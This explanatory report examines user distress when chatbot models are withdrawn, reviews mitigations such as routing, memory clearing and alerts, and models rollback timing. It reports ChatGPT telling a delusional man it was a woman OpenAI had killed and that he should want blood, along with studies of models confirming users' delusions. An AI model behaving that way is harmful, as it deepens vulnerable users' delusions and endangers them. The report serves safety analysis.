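*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts that used the #Keep4o hashtag over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work. A student described GPT-5 as "wearing the skin of my dead friend" in a message to OpenAI's CEO. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so they can't show how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users.

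In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of reaction to 19 changes to chatbots that people used for companionship. They used automatic classifiers to analyze 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it, and used unrelated forums to adjust for wider trends. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% after a change, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. The second estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −1% to +25%.

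Suicidal expression rose more when a change took away something users relied on for the relationship. Do and colleagues put the removal of GPT-4o in this group. Some of the distress eased within the two weeks, but *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports that negative posts stayed more common for close to a month after the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023. These studies measure language in public forums, not illness. For most kinds of change, Do and colleagues included only events that had already drawn complaints, which probably makes the average effect look worse than that of a typical update.

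An operator should count this distress as a harm of withdrawing a model, but it is also evidence of attachment. De Freitas reviews research in which Reddit users who described their chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely than others to express poor mental health after a change. In the #Keep4o posts, complaints about losing the choice of model went along with demands for users' rights. The Decoder notes, however, that grief was about equally common however strongly people felt forced to switch, so it was apparently more than annoyance at how the company had treated them.

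It is much harder to say whether the attachment was doing harm. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* describes two ways to understand such distress, as grief over a lost source of support or as something like withdrawal from an addiction. A woman whose nightly conversations had helped her through a divorce might write that she couldn't stop crying, and so might the woman who had stopped phoning her sister. People who were relieved to lose the model had little reason to post.

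An operator would have to follow users for longer to tell whether a model had been helping them or holding them back. It could retire the model for a randomly chosen half of willing users two months before the rest, and ask both halves about their sleep, loneliness and time with other people during those months. If the first half felt worse than the other half for two weeks but better by the second month, the model had probably been holding them back. If they still felt worse after two months, it had probably been helping. These are averages, so some users could have been affected in the opposite way.

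Losing a chatbot may be dangerous in another way for someone who has a delusion about it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a 25-year-old man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder whose death in April 2025 it calls "suicide by cop". ChatGPT had claimed to be a woman whom OpenAI had killed, and told him he should want blood. The chatbot produced that story, but actually withdrawing a model could seem to confirm a similar one.

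### Narrower responses

An operator can also intervene in some conversations without withdrawing a model from everyone.

| Response | What changes | What stays the same | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing to another model | Replies in conversations recognized as sensitive | The original model everywhere else | Tests of models |
| Clearing context or memory | What the model reads before it replies | What the user believes and remembers | Tests of models on factual questions |
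| Break reminders | Perhaps how long the user stays | The model and the history | Little or none |
| Alerting a trusted person | Whether someone else knows | The model and the history | No published measurement from OpenAI |

In September 2025, OpenAI started routing some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, whichever model the user had chosen. The switch could happen in the middle of a chat. Based on the replays, if a router sent every harmful conversation from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the share of replies with delusion-related behavior would fall from 50.3% to 15.6%. If it rerouted only 60% of them (an invented figure), the share would be about 29%. The man with the number plates might never trigger the router, because he sounds curious and not distressed. Routing also upset some users. Do and colleagues classed it with GPT-4o's removal as a change that interrupts a relationship.

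The operator could instead keep the model and change its instructions. When Aquilina and colleagues had models assess the user's distress before replying, the models confirmed delusions as often as before. They did so significantly less often only when they first assessed whether the user was delusional and then drew up guidance on how to respond. Even then, they suggested outside help to these users less often than to users without delusions. The weakest models were also unreliable at recognizing delusions, so this remedy works least well for their users, who need it most.

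Clearing the context removes the earlier replies that a model might otherwise continue. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a simulated user repeatedly push a wrong answer to a factual question and then stop. Deleting the conversation returned models to their original behavior in all 14 combinations of model and question set, which is close to guaranteed because deletion also removes the pressure. Repairs that left the conversation in place, such as having the user take the claim back, worked in only two or three of the 14, which is a good reason not to rely on a corrective message.

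Deleting a history can also remove information that would help a model recognize that the user is unwell. An operator could delete the notes that describe the plates as real messages and keep a note that he has become preoccupied with them. Even then, he can still paste his log into the new conversation.

There is even less evidence that break reminders work. In 2023 Microsoft temporarily capped the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after long ones went wrong. A cap at least forces a new start, whereas a user can dismiss a reminder and carry on with the same model and history. It is unknown whether even a strict time limit would prevent dependence.

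A trusted person might help with what the software can't change. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adult users choose someone to be notified when the user may need support. Parents of teenage users could already get such notifications. OpenAI didn't report any measured effect. False alarms would be a serious problem. In the earlier example, only one in ten of the detector's flags was right, so nine out of ten notifications would worry a relative for nothing. A relative's advice also doesn't always work, as Brooks's brother discovered.

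### When an abrupt end does harm

The most drastic response within a conversation is to end it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* compares a hard refusal to a psychotherapist who walks out when the conversation becomes difficult. Patients tend to do better when they and their therapist repair a breakdown in their relationship. On a crisis line, an unplanned disconnection can interrupt efforts to calm the caller and arrange further help.

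This evidence is indirect. Patients who leave therapy early may do so because they are already getting worse, and a chatbot is not a therapist. The article proposes supervised experiments that compare different ways of ending a conversation. Until someone runs them, it seems safer for a chatbot to decline to discuss a method of suicide but keep talking about what happened that day than to stop replying.

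A rollback doesn't end the conversation, but an attached user may feel as if someone else has replaced their therapist. Advance warning might soften this. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they knew beforehand that an AI interaction was about to end, particularly if they were strongly attached. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o. Giving that much notice before withdrawing a harmful version would prolong the harm, so the operator would have to switch first and explain on the same day.

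Practical help, such as a way to export conversations, may matter too. In the Reddit data, the odds of lonely language rose more after changes where the company offered users no such help. An export could comfort a lonely user, but it would also give the man with the number plates a permanent record of the chatbot agreeing with him for six weeks.

### What lasting harm means for the threshold

If the harm continues after a model version is withdrawn, a late rollback mainly protects people whom that version has not yet affected. In the earlier invented example, 500 million users each face an extra risk of one in 100,000 per week, so 5,000 people a week start on a course that ends in harm. Suppose the version would have stayed in use for 20 weeks without a rollback.

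| Rollback at the end of | People already on a harmful course | People spared because they never start |
|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Week 6 | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| Week 10 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Week 15 | 75,000 | 25,000 |

Some people in the middle column would improve once the replies changed, particularly those in their first days, but nobody knows how many. With a delay of about ten weeks, as in the earlier example, the outcome for half of the people at risk would depend on that recovery rate.

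An operator therefore has good reason to act in stages. When a version has used half of its error budget, the operator could stop giving it to new users and route suspect conversations elsewhere, since doing so by mistake would do little harm. The operator would still roll back when the budget ran out. It would then have to check the memories the bad version saved and offer help to the flagged users, because restoring the old model does neither.

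The operator should judge the rollback by new cases rather than by whether the number of flagged users falls at once. People who are already delusional may keep triggering flags for weeks.

Flags that persist after a rollback could show how long the harm lasts, which no study has settled. The randomly chosen comparison group and everyone else are then using the same model again. If the people who had the bad version still have 14 more flagged users per 100,000 than the comparison group in the first week, and seven more in the eighth, half of the excess remains after about two months. Some of those flags might come from distress at losing a version they liked, so the operator would need to talk to flagged users as well as count them.
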